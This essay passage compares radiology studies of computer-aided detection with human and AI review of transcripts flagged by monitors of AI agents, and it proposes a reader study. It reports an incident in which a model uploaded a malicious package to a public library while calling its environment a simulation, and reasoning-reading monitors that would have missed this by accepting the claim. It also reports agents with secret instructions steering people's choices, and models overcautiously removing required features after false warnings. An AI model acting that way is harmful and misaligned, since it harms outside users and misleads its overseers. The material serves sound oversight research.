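A serious incident at Anthropic shows how long such a question can stay open. During a security exercise, a configuration mistake let Claude Mythos 5 reach the real internet. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the environment a simulation, and in July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had apparently believed this.

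The researchers later tested that explanation by showing separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas during the incident the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only 1% of its actions. When the researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement stopped the upload. Tools that read the model's activations "weakly suggested" that in some cases its statements did not match its internal state. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

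If a team of specialists with several methods can't settle the matter, an ordinary reviewer will rarely learn whether she was right about a flag. Radiologists don't get much feedback on missed cancers either, so their habit of dismissing marks may well carry over to reviewers of model internals. The improvement with practice in the Swedish MASAI trial is less likely to carry over, because it may have come from feedback.

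This difference matters much less when the question is what a model did. Nobody doubts that the package was uploaded. A reviewer deciding whether an agent broke a rule or misreported its work can often check the records, so her situation is closer to a radiologist's.

### Transcripts that nobody opens

In nearly all the mammography studies, a person looked at every woman's images whether or not the software marked them. People don't read most AI transcripts. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week, and that people read about 50. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, people read about one per one to two million. These figures cover AI monitors in general, so they don't show how many flags came from model internals.

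In the experiments, readers' detection rate for cancers that the software had missed was 25 to 32 percentage points lower. That result doesn't apply to a transcript nobody opens, because no reviewer can notice anything in it. Whether anyone opens it depends on the company's choice of threshold and the size of its random samples. The closest parallel in radiology is the Spanish study that left low-risk mammograms to the software alone.

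The experiments are still relevant to the transcripts that people do read, including any random samples of unflagged ones.

### How many flags are right

Screening programmes have a rough estimate of how common cancer is, but nobody has one for how common misconduct by AI is. Conti and colleagues describe an early analysis of the MASAI trial in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, so two different methods gave similar figures.

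After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as severe. That is a rate of about one run in 69 million, but it covers only one rare kind of harm in a deliberately broad collection of transcripts, and it assumes that Claude overlooked nothing. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of transcripts with internet access.

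Without a known prevalence, a developer can't calculate how likely a flag is to be right. At the prevalence of one in 10,000 assumed earlier, about one in 350 of the AgentDecept probe's flags would be right. At a prevalence of one in 69 million, about one in 2.5 million would be. Radiology therefore offers evidence about which way flags will push reviewers, but little evidence about how often those reviewers will be wrong.

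Anthropic's later stages also use software to reduce 100,000 flags to 50 before people review them. If the filter works well, a large share of those 50 will be real problems, and reviewers will have less reason to dismiss flags out of habit, as radiologists did after seeing hundreds of false marks for every true one. In that case, the German PRAIM study is the better guide, because its radiologists saw few alerts and changed their minds after almost half of them.

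A good filter can't make up for a shortage of reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues point out that if an incident produced 5,000 flags at once, reviewers clearing 50 a week would need about two years, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

Filters can also fail because what a model writes persuades them that its behaviour is harmless, a problem with no counterpart in mammography. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated. These monitors caught the other incidents tested, and separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the Mythos 5 behaviour.

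### New models every few months

Mammogram software changes between versions while breast anatomy stays the same, but in AI the model under examination changes too. A probe trained on one model may fail on its successor, and a reviewer's sense of how far to trust the probe goes out of date at the same time. This makes it more relevant that the readers tested by Alberdi and colleagues mostly failed to notice that their software was performing much worse than before. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (Kocak, 2026) lists continuous monitoring for such changes among the requirements for responsible use, and AI developers would need it more often than hospitals do.

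To check whether an AI judge still works on a new model, a developer needs freshly labelled transcripts from that model. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) explains that regularly testing the judge on old transcripts with known answers shows only whether the judge has changed. If the new model misbehaves in a way that an unchanged judge doesn't detect, the judge's score on the old transcripts stays the same.

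The comparison also breaks because a model trained against a detector might learn to behave in ways the detector misses, whereas a tumour doesn't change in response to screening.

### Will there be human reviewers at all?

A sceptic could argue that the comparison is pointless because AI reviewers are replacing people. People already read only a tiny fraction of flagged transcripts, and Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect AI agents to run AI research without human involvement by 2027 or 2028.

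For now, people still decide what to do about the most serious flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. Someone then has to decide whether the model is dangerous or the test was badly built. In OpenAI's September case, a person began reviewing the flag within minutes, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Pistillo and colleagues also report that people still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model.

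These people will mostly receive an AI's conclusion rather than a mark on a transcript. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people they advised chose that option 86% of the time. People would sometimes have chosen that option anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence. But it suggests the same danger as the radiology experiments with complete assessments.

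The sceptic is therefore right about most of the reading but wrong about the cases that matter most, at least until companies hand over the final decisions too. As people read fewer transcripts, radiology studies of marks on images become less relevant and studies of confident verdicts become more relevant.

### AI reviewers can rely on flags too much

Replacing people with AI reviewers wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. No published experiment seems to have given AI reviewers right and wrong flags from a probe. A test by Karvonen and colleagues comes close. In it, an activation verbaliser's descriptions made one of three language models much worse at predicting another model's behaviour. Several experiments have used other kinds of signal.

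In the most informative study, *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find security flaws in pairs of functions, one with a flaw and one with it repaired. The models also received notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes were true, and others falsely stated that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing.

Falsely reassuring notes lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. When notes were falsely reassuring, having one model verify each note in a separate step raised its accuracy by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could be chance.

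The experienced breast readers were similarly misled more by what the software missed than by its false marks. But this experiment stated its false reassurance explicitly, so it was more like the "normal" tag in PRAIM than a missing mark. The models could also check every alarm against the code. An AI reviewer can't check a deception flag that way, and may be much worse at rejecting false flags.

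Models that act on alarms instead of judging them can comply too readily. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), models wrote programs and then revised them after security warnings, about half of which were false. Some tasks required a network connection that triggered a warning. In 79 of 83 cases the models removed the connection, although their instructions gave the task priority. Human programmers usually ignore false warnings. An AI that both reviews flags and acts on them might therefore stop harmless work more often than a person would.

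Earlier scores can also influence AI judges. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight judges with and without the scores from an earlier evaluation. Seven changed their own scores when shown the earlier ones, by amounts ranging from negligible to fairly large. The experiment used only 20 texts, so the size of these changes may differ elsewhere. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites similar results and an exception, in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer.

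Developers can at least keep an AI reviewer from seeing a flag until it has reached a verdict. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), on software that screens cryptocurrency payments, takes this approach because instructions to ignore a score had failed in earlier research. Reading the case before seeing the flag had mixed results for people, partly because they remember their first answer and defend it. A developer can have a fresh copy of the model read each transcript without the flag, then compare its verdict with the one reached with the flag.

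### A reader study for flagged internals

Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers behind the monitors. Anthropic did not run extensive evaluations of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. The design below would measure the main effects. Its numbers are assumptions that should be replaced with pilot data.

The study would need about 72 reviewers, some who already review AI transcripts and some who are newly trained. Both groups matter because CAD affected weaker and stronger mammogram readers differently. For comparison, Kocak describes a prostate study with 61 readers and 360 scans, and a chest X-ray study with 30 readers and 120 images.

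Each reviewer would judge 300 transcripts. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours, or 1,800 hours for the whole group. Reviewers should judge whether the agent broke its instructions or gave a false account of its work, because they can check both against records of its actions. Asking whether the agent *meant* to deceive would raise the problems that Smith and colleagues describe. The harmful transcripts could include some from models with an implanted behaviour and some from agents that misbehaved without such training, since tools for reading internals may work better on the first kind.

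A fifth of the transcripts would be harmful. That is far more than in ordinary use, but it could be realistic for a queue that software has already filtered. The researchers would run a real probe on a large collection and select transcripts to get this mix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Harmless | 30 | 210 | 240 |
| Total | 75 | 225 | 300 |

The false flags and missed cases would then be the probe's own mistakes, along with any misleading explanations attached to them. The probe is wrong on 15% of these transcripts, whereas the AI in the experiment by Taib and colleagues was wrong on nearly half of the mammograms. Readers who notice that many errors may stop trusting a tool they would normally rely on.

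Each reviewer would read 300 transcripts in three arms: 100 without flags, 100 with flags, and 100 with flags plus an explanation from an activation verbaliser. A flag would be a highlighted passage with the label "possible deception". In the radiology studies, readers usually saw the same images in every condition. Here, each reviewer should read each transcript only once, because a story about an agent that deleted the wrong files is easier to remember than a mammogram. The researchers would rotate the transcripts so that each appears equally often in every arm, and use all six possible orders of the arms.

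Before the main experiment, reviewers would judge 40 practice transcripts and learn the right answers. This would teach them how reliable the flags are and provide an independent measure of their skill.

**Outcomes.** Reviewers would decide whether to report each transcript, name the passage that convinced them and state their confidence. The passage would show whether they reported the transcript for the right reason. Asking reviewers whether the flags influenced them would be of little use. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which invented asking prices swayed estate agents' house valuations as much as students', but the agents largely denied being influenced, while the students admitted it.

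Comparing the two arms with flags would show whether explanations help. Conti and colleagues recommend explanations to keep radiologists from trusting AI too much, but on the 30 false flags, a verbaliser's explanation could make reviewers more likely to report a harmless transcript.

**Sample size.** For an 80% chance of detecting a change from one share, p, to another, q, each arm needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

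independent judgements. Judgements in this study are not independent, because some reviewers trust flags more than others and some transcripts are more misleading. Doubling n is a rough allowance for this. The first row below assumes that flags lower the detection of missed cases by 15 percentage points, about half the drop in the radiology experiments.

| Outcome | Without flags | With flags | n | n doubled | Judgements per arm |
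|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases that reviewers report | 60% | 45% | 170 | 340 | 360 |
| Falsely flagged transcripts that reviewers report | 10% | 18% | 291 | 583 | 720 |
| Correctly flagged transcripts that reviewers report | 60% | 69% | 440 | 880 | 1,080 |

The study could therefore detect effects of this size but could not detect much smaller ones. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% in the share of harmless transcripts wrongly reported, the example in the previous section, would require more than ten times as many judgements of false flags.

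If everyone read the same 300 transcripts, the result for missed cases would depend on only 15 of them, and a few unusual ones could skew it. The researchers should prepare three sets of 300 and give each to 24 reviewers, which triples the number of missed cases to 45 without adding reading time. They could also run several AI reviewers on the same transcripts at little extra cost, which would give the first direct comparison between people and AI on flags from model internals.

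The high share of harmful transcripts remains a weakness, as in radiology's enriched case sets. At a rate of one in 50, with the same number of transcripts, each person would see only 6 harmful ones instead of 60. Developers could better study low rates by inserting known cases into the real queue. Clinical laboratories in the United States already have to process samples whose results the inspectors know. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitors raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months and that many came from the company's own deliberate tests, so OpenAI could count how often reviewers dismissed alerts from those tests.

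Adding 5 known cases to each week's 50 transcripts would give 260 a year. If reviewers missed 30% of them, the estimated miss rate would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points. After three months, when a new model may already have replaced the old one, the margin would still be about 11 points. Reviewers may also read more carefully if they suspect a test, so the true miss rate could be higher than the estimate.
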